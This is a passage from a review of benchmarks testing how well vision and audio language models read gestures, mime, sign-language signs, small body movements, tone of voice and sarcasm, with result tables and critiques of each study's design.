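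The gesture starts before the speaker says the word in 97.5% of cases and ends after it in 85.7%. The word "spiral" lasts 0.46 seconds on average and the gesture lasts 2.17 seconds, so a system that analyses only the moment of the word misses most of the movement.

Hegde and colleagues set two main tasks. In the first, the system had to decide whether a clip contains a depicting gesture, using 2,000 test clips with one and 2,000 without. In the second, it saw only clips with such a gesture and had to name the word from a list of 100. Their own specialist model uses an encoder that was trained on sign-language videos and processes a separate crop of each hand. The general models received a prompt but no training on the task.

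| System | Depicting gesture or not | Correct word | Correct word among first five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 75.8% | 18.4% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 (2026) | 67.3% | 14.0% | 30.2% |
| InternVL | 61.6% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.1% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Gemini did better than JEGAL, an earlier specialist model for gestures, which scored 63.9% and 10.4% even after fine-tuning on GRW. The two open general models were much weaker, and Qwen3-VL was only about five points above guessing on the yes-or-no task.

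Even Gemini would be less reliable in practice than its 67.3% suggests, because depicting gestures appear in half of the test clips but only about 12% of the whole dataset. Gemini found 71% of these gestures but also wrongly flagged about 37% of the other clips. At those rates, in 1,000 clips with the whole dataset's proportions, it would correctly flag 88 of the roughly 124 clips with a depicting gesture and wrongly flag another 324, so only about one flag in five would be right. For the specialist, slightly more than one in three would be right. Ordinary speech probably contains even fewer depicting gestures, since GRW consists of clips around words that people tend to act out.

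Gemini's stated confidence doesn't help a user pick out the correct flags. When it gave a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 68% of the time, hardly more often than usual. The specialist was right 93% of the time at that level of confidence, but those flags covered only 35% of the depicting gestures.

Some of this reliability comes from context. The specialist classifies four seconds of video but receives ten, including the surrounding movement. Because beat gestures are frequent and repetitive, ten seconds give an impression of how a person usually moves while talking. If a lecturer chops the air in every sentence, another chop is probably emphasis, but a sudden circle probably depicts something. With only four seconds of video, the specialist's confident flags were right 87.3% of the time, 5.9 points less often than with ten. Twelve seconds brought no further gain. Gemini's prompt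 mentions only a short clip, so Gemini probably lacked this context, which may explain some of the specialist's lead.

The scores for naming the word are low partly because several words can fit the same movement. When the specialist answers "tiny" instead of "little", or "global" instead of "round", the answer fits just as well but counts as wrong. Counting the first five guesses allows for such cases, and Gemini was then right 30% of the time. It was also less precise than the specialist about when the gesture happened. On a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap with the true interval, Gemini averaged 0.47, the specialist 0.67 and random guesses 0.20.

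Hegde and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how far 14% is below human performance. The annotators can't serve as a human baseline, because they already knew the word and could hear the speaker. They were told to accept only gestures that viewers would recognise without sound, which suggests that people would do reasonably well, although nobody could reliably tell a "hello" from a "bye" with the sound off.

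A model with the soundtrack loses little by missing gestures like those in GRW, because they repeat a word that the speaker also says. Missing the baseball fan's arc would matter more. GRW labels each gesture with a spoken word, so it can't test whether a model notices information that only the hands convey.

### Emblems in different countries

The meaning of an emblem can change from place to place. Richard Nixon offended people in South America by making the OK sign with both hands. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can be offensive in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on such differences, with 288 pairings of 25 emblems and 85 countries. About five people from the country's part of the world rated each pairing as hateful, offensive, rude or inoffensive. A gesture counted as offensive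 in a country if at least three people gave it a negative rating or at least one called it hateful.

Researchers showed photographs of gestures to GPT-4o and seven open models and asked how offensive each gesture was in a named country. GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive gesture-country pairs, but also 58% of the inoffensive ones. The 87% is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because a model that called every gesture offensive would flag 100% of the offensive pairs.

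The researchers then asked about ten gestures that are harmless in the United States, using their American meaning, with questions such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" In countries where the gesture is offensive, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 82.8% of the time. It therefore called most gestures offensive when asked about offence, and acceptable when asked about meanings such as good luck. The wording seems to have affected its answers more than the country did, although the two questions covered different sets of gestures.

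Yerukola and colleagues conclude that the models default to American meanings. But the question in the photograph test supplies the American meaning, so a model that tends to agree with users would make the same mistake. Their test of image generators is better evidence because the prompts did not say which gesture to draw, so the American meaning must have come from the models. One prompt, for example, asked for a person making a gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam. In countries where the American gesture is offensive, DALL-E 3 still drew it 84.1% of the time and Imagen 3 60.5% of the time.

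Among the models that received photographs, Phi-3 and PaliGemma had much lower error rates on the good-luck questions, 13% and 16%. But the right answer to these questions was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have made no errors. Adding a description of the scene to the offensiveness question didn't help. The models that already flagged too many gestures flagged even more, and they correctly cleared only 15–33% of the inoffensive ones.

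The ratings are approximate. The researchers recruited raters by region, so someone from a neighbouring country may have rated a gesture for Vietnam, and all the raters answered in English. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to models from late 2026.

### Traffic signals by hand

At a junction, a misread gesture can cause an accident. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a 2025 survey of data on road scenes, notes that a traffic officer's instruction has the highest priority, so a self-driving car would have to obey it even against a green light. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three small open models on traffic gestures in April 2025. The researchers filmed one actor in front of a white wall making eight signals to an imaginary driver, such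 as "stop", "reverse" and "follow", in clips of one to four seconds. The models received 62 samples of eight frames each and chose from nine labels.

VideoLLaMA3 reached an F1 of 0.39, Qwen2 0.17 and VideoLLaMA2 0.14. Descriptions written by licensed drivers, which the researchers converted into the same labels, scored 0.70. Qwen2 and VideoLLaMA2 barely distinguished between gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 samples and "hail" for the other six, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times. As with GPT-4o's "neutral" in FERBench, their scores mostly measure how often their most common answer was correct.

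The samples were also short. Eight consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover just over a quarter of a second, while the gestures lasted up to several seconds. This may explain why the drivers scored only 0.70, even though, unlike the models, they knew the whole video and its title. In the clip for "reverse", the actor repeatedly pushes both palms towards the car. One driver described this as a signal to stop or slow down, and a raised palm looks the same in both cases in a quarter of a second of video. The models still misread the gesture when given more frames. VideoLLaMA2 still answered "stop" when it received the whole clip, and Qwen2 described a wave of greeting.

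Models can also report gestures that nobody made. Bossen and colleagues showed ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a picture of a girl walking in front of a car with her arms at her sides. It answered that she was raising one arm and waving or pointing.

The researchers left GPT-4o out of the main test because they wanted models that could run inside a car without an internet connection. The test therefore gives little evidence about the strongest models, even those of 2025. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes the same recordings and still concludes that reading moving traffic gestures from video alone is not reliable enough for safety-critical decisions.

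*SafeGesture* (August 2026) tests whether a model can name a hand gesture in an image and choose the safe action for a described situation, and it scores the two steps separately. A model that names the gesture correctly but chooses the wrong action has misjudged the situation. Because the test uses still images, it can't include signals that depend on movement, such as "reverse".

Suitable recordings are scarce. The 2025 survey found only one public dataset of traffic police gestures. It contains 21 videos, some shot indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese police signals. Bossen and colleagues also filmed 18 videos of real officers directing cars around a bicycle race, but published them without labels.

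### Mime

Mime conveys actions without words or objects. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025), Cho, Lin and colleagues recorded two actors in a motion-capture studio miming actions such as shooting a basketball, playing the violin and lifting a barbell. They transferred the movements to a computer-animated character, so they could change the character, background and camera angle without changing the movement. Their test, MIME, has 86 mimed actions. Models either picked the action from four options or named it in their own words, and 60 people answered the same questions.

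For comparison, the researchers collected videos of the same actions with real barbells, violins and basketball courts. The models answered multiple-choice questions about these videos nearly perfectly. On the mimed versions, the best of the six models, Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), scored 52.3%, and GPT-4o mini (2024) scored 41.9%. People scored 99.6%.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the ordinary videos are real footage and the mimes are animations. The models may also have trained on some of the ordinary videos. Changing only the background gives clearer evidence.

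| Version of the mime | Gemini, four options | Gemini, own words | People, four options | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank background | 52.3% | 19.8% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| Matching background | 68.6% | 51.2% | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Misleading background | 37.2% | 12.8% | 99.2% | 93.4% |
| Misleading background and a spacesuit | 36.1% | 3.5% | 99.2% | 95.0% |

A matching background, such as a basketball court, more than doubled the chance that Gemini would name the character's action in its own words. A misleading background made its answers worse. When the character climbed in front of a concert hall, for example, Gemini said that he was conducting an orchestra. People's scores barely changed with the background. The improvement with a matching background doesn't mean that Gemini understood the movement better, since a basketball court suggests the right answer even without the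 character.

Cho and colleagues also asked Gemini to describe each movement before naming it. With a blank background, 54% of its descriptions were only partly correct and 16% were completely wrong. In a further 13% of cases, it described the movement correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Of the three abilities from the first section, detection accounted for most of the failures. Gemini can explain what a basketball shot is, but it often couldn't describe the arm movements correctly.

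With three worked examples, GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice score rose from 41.9% to 74.4%, but its score when answering in its own words fell slightly, from 11.6% to 9.3%. The examples more likely taught it how to choose among the options than how to recognise movements, because better recognition should have raised both scores.

*MIMEQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) uses film of real performers, so animation can't explain its results. It has 806 questions about 101 mime videos from YouTube, most of them several minutes long. The questions have three levels. The most basic are about what imaginary object or activity a performer is showing. Questions about a scene cover the order of events and people's feelings and intentions. Questions about the whole video cover, for example, what a character believes or whether the characters behaved well. Models answered in their own words,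 and GPT-4o graded the answers, agreeing with a human grader 92% of the time.

People answered 86.0% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 38.3% and GPT-4o (2024) 31.3%. The four open models scored about 20%. The table shows Gemini's results on some question types with and without the video.

| Type of question | People | Gemini with video | Gemini without video | Gain from the video |
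|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary object or activity | 89.8% | 28.4% | 4.4% | 24.0 points |
| Feelings in a scene | 83.9% | 43.7% | 19.5% | 24.2 points |
| Intentions in a scene | 87.3% | 31.6% | 10.8% | 20.8 points |
| Characters' beliefs and wishes | 93.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% | 22.7 points |
| All questions | 86.0% | 38.3% | 15.5% | 22.8 points |

Gemini scores higher on questions about a character's mind than on questions about imaginary objects, such as an invisible violin. The video adds about the same number of points in both cases. The difference comes almost entirely from the questions, because a question about beliefs or wishes often reveals part of the story. The video added very little for the open models, and on imaginary objects Qwen2.5-VL scored lower with it (6.6%) than without it (9.5%).

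Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues categorized Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on 20 of the videos. About 40% began with the model misidentifying an imaginary object. In one sketch, a performer lifts two invisible children onto his shoulders and then juggles them. Gemini interpreted his movements as grabbing a trapeze, but when the researchers mentioned the children in the question, it correctly answered that he juggled them.

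In other cases, the wording of the question misled the model. In one sketch, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. When asked how the surgeons' actions matched their professionalism, Gemini 1.5 Pro described their professional conduct. Written clues in the videos helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.8% on videos that contained signs or banners and 31.8% on videos with no meaningful text.

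Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-72B on most of the questions raised its overall score on the remaining ones from 22.5% to 26.6%, but its score on imaginary objects stayed at 7.1%. In another test, on a sample of the videos, a specialist model tracked the performer's skeleton and named an action every ten seconds, and Qwen received these labels as text. Qwen's score on imaginary objects rose from 2.3% to only 7.0%, and its score on beliefs and wishes fell from 52% to 35%. The specialist model had only 60 labels to choose from and sometimes labelled a quarrel as nausea or vomiting.

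Psychologists sometimes show only points of light at a performer's joints, and people can recognise a body in them even from a single frame. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) gives examples of models' responses to such images. An early version of Gemini 2.0 described the dots as a constellation, and later versions recognised a body much better. However, turning the picture by 20 degrees disrupted the answers of all the models shown, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models seem to recognise a body partly by its familiar upright position.

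### Signs from a sign language

Signs are useful for testing whether models can connect the form of a hand movement with a meaning, but sign languages are full languages, each with its own grammar and vocabulary. Signers communicate mainly with their hands, and they build each sign from a limited set of handshapes, movements and places on or near the body, much as speakers build words from consonants and vowels. Gestures made while speaking have no such system. They are optional, vary from speaker to speaker and rely on the words around them.

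Many signs resemble what they mean. In Sign Language of the Netherlands, the sign for "telephone" is a hand with two fingers extended, held at the head, and someone who has never learned the language might guess its meaning. The sign for "sugar" is also made at the head, with all the fingers extended, but nothing about it suggests sugar.

*The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (Keleş, Özyürek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 96 signs from this language, 64 that resemble their meaning and 32 that do not. The models received eight frames from each video, which lasted about 2.4 seconds, and had to choose the sign's meaning from all 96 possibilities, or from ten in an easier version. They also had to describe each sign's form, including the hand shape, where the sign was made, its path of movement and whether it used one or two hands.

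| | Meaning, 96 options | Meaning, 10 options | Form of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language | 59% | – | – |
| Hearing people who knew no sign language | 42% | – | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 29% | 49% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 15% | 43% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 4% | 20% | 57% |
| Guessing | 1% | 10% | – |

Neither the deaf signer nor the hearing participants knew the Dutch signs, so their scores measure how much of a sign's meaning people can infer from its form. The deaf signer inferred more, which suggests that experience with one sign language helps with the signs of another. Gemini recognised 28 of the 96 signs and the hearing participants 40. This gap is much smaller than in the mime tests, but it is less certain because the hearing group had only four students, who judged 24 signs each, and Gemini's training data may have included some Dutch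 signs.

GPT-5.4 described the form of the signs almost as accurately as Gemini but recognised only half as many. Across all 17 models, however, those that described the form better also tended to recognise more meanings, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Keleş and colleagues regard this as evidence that reading the form supports reading the meaning. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a general difference in ability between strong and weak models would produce the same pattern.

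Handshape was among the hardest features, and only the commercial models identified more than half of the handshapes correctly. Models were much better at identifying where on the body a sign was made. Signers also acquire location before handshape. The same pattern would be expected from a coarse picture, because a raised arm takes up many more pixels than a bent finger.

A further task suggests that some models rely on shape more than movement. People rated how closely each sign resembled its meaning, and models did the same after being told the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings agreed best with people's (rank correlation 0.77). People gave higher ratings to signs that imitate an action, such as brushing teeth, than to signs that show the shape of an object, such as a butterfly's wings. Most of the open models rated the object signs higher. The shape of a butterfly's wings can be clear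 in a single frame, but it takes several frames to show brushing.

### Small body movements

The movements in these tests are deliberate, and performers and signers make them large enough to understand. People also make small spontaneous movements, which researchers call micro-actions. A job candidate might touch his neck before answering, for example, without meaning to communicate anything, and the movement may last only a second. *MA-Bench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 videos of micro-actions, which last 2.1 seconds on average. The videos come from recordings of psychological interviews and show 52 kinds of movement, such as turning the head or shaking the body.

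The 12,000 questions have three levels. Perception questions require a model to identify the movement and the body part that moved. Relation questions are yes-or-no questions about how the movement unfolded, such as its direction, the order of its parts or whether two body parts came closer together. Interpretation questions require the model to describe the movement in its own words and justify the label it chose. The levels distinguish between models that miss a movement, models that detect it but get the details wrong, and models that choose the right option but can't explain why. No level tests whether a model can infer from context what the person felt.

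The table gives accuracy on the perception and relation questions. The last column is for Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning on about 20,500 similar videos of other people.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 14.7% | 20.5% | 43.0% | 32.2% | 47.9% |
| Exact movement | 20.0% | 30.7% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 32.6% |
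| Details of one movement | 50.0% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 56.1% | 60.3% |
| Relations among several movements | 50.0% | 62.4% | 60.5% | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Order of movements | 50.0% | 49.3% | 55.5% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Distance between two body parts | 50.0% | 55.1% | 57.3% | 54.7% | 53.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) often identified which part of the body moved, by far its clearest advantage over guessing. On the yes-or-no questions, it was only 6 to 11 points above chance. GPT-4o graded the written descriptions and explanations, giving Gemini's an average of 0.76 out of 5 and its own 0.73.

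Fine-tuning made Qwen much better at naming the body part, but its score for identifying the exact movement fell by more than four points, and it stayed at chance on the order of movements. Its score for written answers rose from 0.75 to 1.69 out of 5. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected style, because the researchers used the same tools to generate the training descriptions and the test questions.

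Giving Qwen more frames made almost no difference. It averaged 46.6% with four frames, 47.0% with eight and 46.7% with 16, although 16 frames of a two-second clip should be enough to capture most head or hand movements. Extra frames also did little for the general models discussed in the section on tokens.

Li, Gu and colleagues report no human scores, and some of their questions may be hard for people too. To write the questions, they used software to track tiny movements in each part of the body and a language model to turn the measurements into text. Human annotators checked the questions against the videos, but checking an answer while replaying a video is easier than noticing a slight movement during an interview.

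## Tone of voice

A model that misses a speaker's tone of voice can miss the whole meaning, since a sarcastic speaker means roughly the opposite of the literal words. Missing a gesture often matters less, because the speaker usually says the same thing in words.

### What the voice adds to the words

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much a recording reveals about an utterance beyond its transcript. Their unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the information that a channel $X$ (the transcript or the sound) carries about a feature $Y$ (such as sarcasm) is the amount by which it reduces that uncertainty:

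$$\text{MI}(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the channel, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. To estimate $H(Y\mid X)$, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the feature, using GPT-2 for transcripts and Whisper's encoder for sound.

To study sarcasm, one study used 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. The sound carried about 0.22 bits of information about whether a line was sarcastic, and the transcript about 0.02. These amounts are equivalent to guessing correctly 77% and 58% of the time, always with the same confidence. For emotion in podcast speech, the sound again carried more than ten times as much information as the transcript. For telling questions from other sentences, it carried only 2.4 times as much, because English word order often marks a question. The voice matters most in sentences such as "You're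 leaving already?", where only the rising pitch shows that the speaker is asking.

These ratios probably overstate the advantage of sound. The classifiers received one sentence at a time, and the rest of a conversation would greatly help a reader of the transcript. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger language model might extract more from the words. Comedy soundtracks can also contain audience laughter, which may have helped the sound classifier.

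One of the paper's examples of a sentence that is ambiguous in writing is "I really love this place!" Suppose that two diners say it on the same evening, one over an excellent dessert and the other after waiting 50 minutes for cold soup. Plausible recordings might differ like this:

| | Sincere | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Words | I really love this place | I really love this place |
| Length | 1.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
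| Average pitch | 220 hertz | 195 hertz |
| Loudest word | "love" | "really" |
| Pause | none | a quarter of a second before "love" |
| Sound afterwards | a short laugh | a sigh |

*When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared sarcastic and sincere lines from American sitcoms and found that the sarcastic ones had louder peaks, lower pitch and longer duration, which is the usual pattern in English. But the averages were close. Cohen's $d$ measures such a gap as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The strongest English cue, peak loudness, had a $d$ of 0.47. If both groups follow a bell curve, a listener who used only this cue would be right about 59% of the time. In Mandarin stand-up comedy, the strongest cue was total pause length, with a $d$ of 0.80, which would make the listener right about 66% of the time.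 Average pitch was not among the leading cues there. A listener therefore has to combine several weak cues, and the right combination depends on the language.

### How much of the sound a model needs

Some speech models convert speech into discrete tokens from a fixed set, while others, such as Qwen3.5-Omni, use continuous vectors, which can take any value. At one vector every 160 milliseconds, the diner's sincere five-word sentence takes up about 8 vectors, and the slower, sarcastic version takes up about 12, so even the number of vectors reflects the difference in pace. A transcription pipeline would pass on the same five words for both.

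TextPro-SLM (May 2026), from Cui and colleagues, compresses the voice much further, into one averaged vector placed in front of the transcript. This prosody embedding takes up one position in the input, however long the sentence is. A second version uses one such vector for every five text tokens. Cui and colleagues tested both versions on multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent, and compared them with Qwen2.5-Omni, which uses the full stream of audio tokens.

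| Model (7 billion parameters) | Emotion | Gender | Age | Accent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.8% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| TextPro-SLM, one vector | 60.5% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| TextPro-SLM, one vector per five text tokens | 57.7% | 88.8% | 66.7% | 50.2% | 65.8% |
| One vector, from the unmodified Whisper | 47.3% | 77.7% | 55.5% | 32.2% | 53.2% |

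Adding more vectors raised the average score by one point. Improving the vector helped far more. The version that used the original Whisper, without the extra training to preserve the voice, scored 11.6 points lower. Cui and colleagues conclude that speech models need the meaning of the words more than they need extra acoustic detail.

The tests support a narrower conclusion because the attributes they covered rarely change within a recording. Gender, age and accent stay constant, and recordings made for emotion tests usually keep to one emotion, so an average loses little. Sarcasm, questions and emphasis depend on where in the sentence the voice changes, and the researchers tested none of them. A single average might still register that the sarcastic diner spoke slowly and at a low pitch, but it is badly suited to recording that "really" was the loudest word. TextPro-SLM's lead over Qwen2.5-Omni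 also comes partly from training on hundreds of hours of speech labelled with the tested attributes.

### Spoken sarcasm

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on two collections in which about half the clips are sarcastic. MUStARD++ has 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms, and MCSD has 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (2025) did on the test clips without training on the task. The scores are F1 averaged over sarcastic and sincere clips, and random guessing would get about 50.

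| Input | English sitcoms | Chinese stand-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| Sound | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Transcript and sound | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Transcript, sound and video frames | 62.2 | 56.3 |

Sound seems to help in English and hurt in Chinese, but the test sets have only 181 and 406 clips, and none of the overall differences is statistically significant. When the model received the sound of the Chinese clips as well as the transcript, it changed 77 answers, all from "not sarcastic" to "sarcastic". Only 34 of these changes (44%) were correct. This is only slightly better than the 37% expected from changing answers at random, since 37% of the clips that the model had called sincere from the transcript were in fact sarcastic. In English, it changed 34 answers in this direction, and 23 of the changes were correct.

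Fine-tuning helped much more than adding an input channel. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 80.3 on the Chinese clips and 70.1 on the English ones, compared with 70.9 and 58.3 for the text-only LLaMA 3. The sound therefore contains evidence of sarcasm that the general model had not learned to use, although the two models differ in more than their input.

To find out what the models were responding to, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni (2025) on the same two collections, after using software to remove audience laughter and background noise. The models received the transcript, the full sound, filtered sound, or the transcript with either kind of sound. The filter removed everything above 300 hertz, which leaves the melody and rhythm of the voice but makes the words unintelligible.

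Neither model could detect sarcasm reliably from the filtered sound alone, and Qwen3-Omni almost never reported any. On the English clips, its F1 was 2.7 points higher with the transcript and full sound than with the transcript alone, but it made more mistakes in total because false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips while missed sarcasm fell by only 7.5%. Its F1 still rose because this version of the score covers only the sarcastic class, and when half the clips contain sarcasm, a model can raise its score by reporting sarcasm more often.

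The researchers then examined the sincere clips that the models judged correctly from the transcript alone but incorrectly once they had the sound. These clips tended to have a high pitch and irregular pauses. Sarcastic speech in the English collection has a lower pitch than sincere speech, so the models were following a stereotype of expressive speech and wrongly treating high pitch as a sign of sarcasm.

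To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues edited other sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses (by about half in the English clips) without changing the words. The models then called 34–61% of the English clips and 19–41% of the Chinese ones sarcastic, depending on the model and the input. The same edits changed 5–17% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers. Giving falsely flagged clips the pitch and pauses of ordinary ones corrected 30–56% of the errors.

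The higher rates are strong evidence that pitch and pauses cause the false alarms. Gemini's lower rates are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose clips that the models had got right, and almost any edit would make some of those answers wrong. Earlier listening experiments suggest that people might also hear some of the altered clips as sarcastic, and neither sarcasm study includes human scores for its clips.

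A specialist model can detect sarcasm better from sound alone. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that looks for mismatches between the overall sound of an utterance and its changes from moment to moment. After training, it classified 73.3% of the MUStARD++ clips correctly, and 63.6% of the podcast speech, where guessing would get 50%. Sarcasm in ordinary conversation is probably closer to the podcasts, because sitcom actors exaggerate their delivery for an audience.

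### Listening to the voice or reading the words

If a man shouts "I hate you!", a model can correctly label him "angry" from the words alone, without using his tone of voice. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) presents the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing, so the words alone don't reveal the style. Qwen2.5-Omni named the style correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for Chroma, 19.7% for Qwen2-Audio and 14.3% for random guessing. Chroma answered "angry" for all seven versions of "Go to hell!", including the laughing one.

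The paper also measures whether a model's answers follow the sentence or the style. It calculates the normalised mutual information between the answers and each of the two, then the sentence's share of the total. This share was 98% for Qwen2-Audio, 84% for Chroma and 27% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The first two models answered much as if they were reading a transcript. The third mostly used the voice, though it still named the style wrongly almost half the time.

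Specialist systems have the same weakness. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) presents clips in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a soldier recording a loving message to his parents in a voice trembling with terror. Accuracy fell for established methods, including a model built only to recognise emotion in speech. Ordinary datasets seldom expose this problem because people who say sad things usually sound sad.

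A model might fail because its encoder loses the tone, because its language model misinterprets it, or because it represents the tone correctly but doesn't use it in the answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested for each possibility in four open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal. They mostly used recordings of the same words spoken with different prosody, such as once as a statement and once as a question.

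Peng and Nuchged first trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output. In the three models with Whisper-style encoders, the classifiers identified emotion with 69–92% accuracy and told questions from statements with 71–81% accuracy. Only Phi-4 lost most of the emotional information in its encoder. These results are compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that Whisper preserves pitch poorly, because their test sorted pitch into ten levels, which takes much more detail than telling happy from sad. Peng and Nuchged then looked for tone in the late layers of the language model and could read the correct category in 8 of 11 combinations of model and task.

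Finally, they compared the model's answers in three conditions: with the transcript, with the sound, and with the transcript plus a written description of the tone. The share of the possible improvement that the sound achieved is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score with sound}-\text{score with transcript}}{\text{score with described tone}-\text{score with transcript}}$$

In 7 of the 11 combinations, the model represented the tone internally but answered less well from the sound than from the written description. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state in the direction that represented "question", for example, its answers moved towards "question", so the information can influence the output. However, this happened whether or not the clip was a question, so the shift does not fix the model's weaker answers from sound.

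### When tone and words disagree naturally

Most tests of this kind use actors or edited speech. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measured how far tone and words disagree in existing recordings. The recordings were acted sentences (eNTERFACE'05), dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* (MELD) and unscripted online monologues (CMU-MOSEI).

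One method places the words and the voice of each utterance on three scales: valence, arousal and dominance, which is how much in control the speaker seems. It averages the ratings of the words in a published list to find their position, and uses a specialist network to estimate the position of the voice. The distance between the two positions gives a disagreement score between 0 and 1. On 180 acted clips, the score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the judgements of two people, who agreed with each other only moderately. The score is approximate because averaging the ratings of single words ignores how they combine in a sentence.

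When OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 received both the transcript and the sound, disagreement made its emotion labels less accurate in all three collections. A one-standard-deviation increase in the disagreement score multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 for the acted sentences, 1.20 for the monologues and 1.15 for the sitcom. These effects are modest. If a model is wrong 42% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.15 raises its error rate to about 45%.

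Jing and Laban also gave the transcripts alone to two models, gpt-5.2 (their text-only reader) and gpt-audio-1.5. In the last two columns, a value above 1 means that the model made more errors when voice and words disagreed, even though it did not receive the voice.

| Collection | gpt-5.2, accuracy | gpt-audio-1.5, accuracy | gpt-5.2, change in error odds | gpt-audio-1.5, change in error odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
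| Acted sentences | 83.2% | 81.8% | × 1.12 | × 0.78 |
| Sitcom dialogue | 59.4% | 60.1% | × 1.03 | × 1.06 |
| Online monologues | 54.3% | 53.6% | × 1.23 | × 1.24 |

The two models were about equally accurate, so the ability to process sound did not make gpt-audio-1.5 a better or worse reader. But they reacted differently to the acted sentences, and only gpt-audio-1.5's result on those is statistically reliable. A researcher who compared gpt-5.2 on transcripts with gpt-audio-1.5 on sound could therefore mistake a difference between models for an effect of the voice.

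The table also weakens the case that the conflict itself causes the errors. In the monologues, disagreement predicted errors equally well with and without the sound, which suggests that the score identifies transcripts that are hard to interpret anyway. Only the acted sentences showed a clear reversal, with disagreement predicting fewer errors without the sound and more errors with it. Several of the effects also weakened or disappeared when Jing and Laban changed the analysis, for example by estimating the tone with a different network.

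With a simple prompt, adding audio to the transcript raised gpt-audio-1.5's accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3% on a test set of acted sentences, but lowered it from 59.7% to 58.0% on the sitcom lines. A longer prompt with rules for resolving conflicts increased the gain to 9.3 points and the loss to 6.6 points. The model thus gets most of its accuracy from the transcript. It does use the voice, since adding it changes the answers, but it isn't good at deciding when to trust it. In nearly a quarter of the sitcom lines where the voice and words strongly conflicted, the voice indicated the right emotion and the words a wrong one.

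Simple classifiers trained on the positions of the voice and the words did better than the language models when voice and words disagreed, and the best was 96% accurate on the acted sentences. Jing and Laban take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in how the language models combine the channels. But the comparison is weak because the actors spoke a fixed set of sentences, each written for one emotion, so a trained classifier can learn which sentence goes with which emotion and hardly need the voice.

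### Coughs, laughter and sighs

Models cannot rely on a transcript to interpret sounds without words. *SCENEBench* (March 2026) tested models on 4,006 clips of coughing, crying, laughing, sneezing and yawning, with all five as answer options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Sound | Flamingo | Qwen2 | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing | 98.0% | 97.2% | 87.6% | 65.3% |
| Coughing | 95.6% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 48.1% |
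| Crying | 90.7% | 69.0% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| Sneezing | 94.9% | 79.2% | 71.6% | 14.0% |
| Yawning | 0.0% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 7.5% |

Laughter was the easiest sound, and the best models recognised nearly all of it. Results for the other sounds varied too much between models to be explained by difficulty alone. Flamingo, an open audio model, identified no yawns but recognised at least 90% of everything else, a gap that an overall average would hide.

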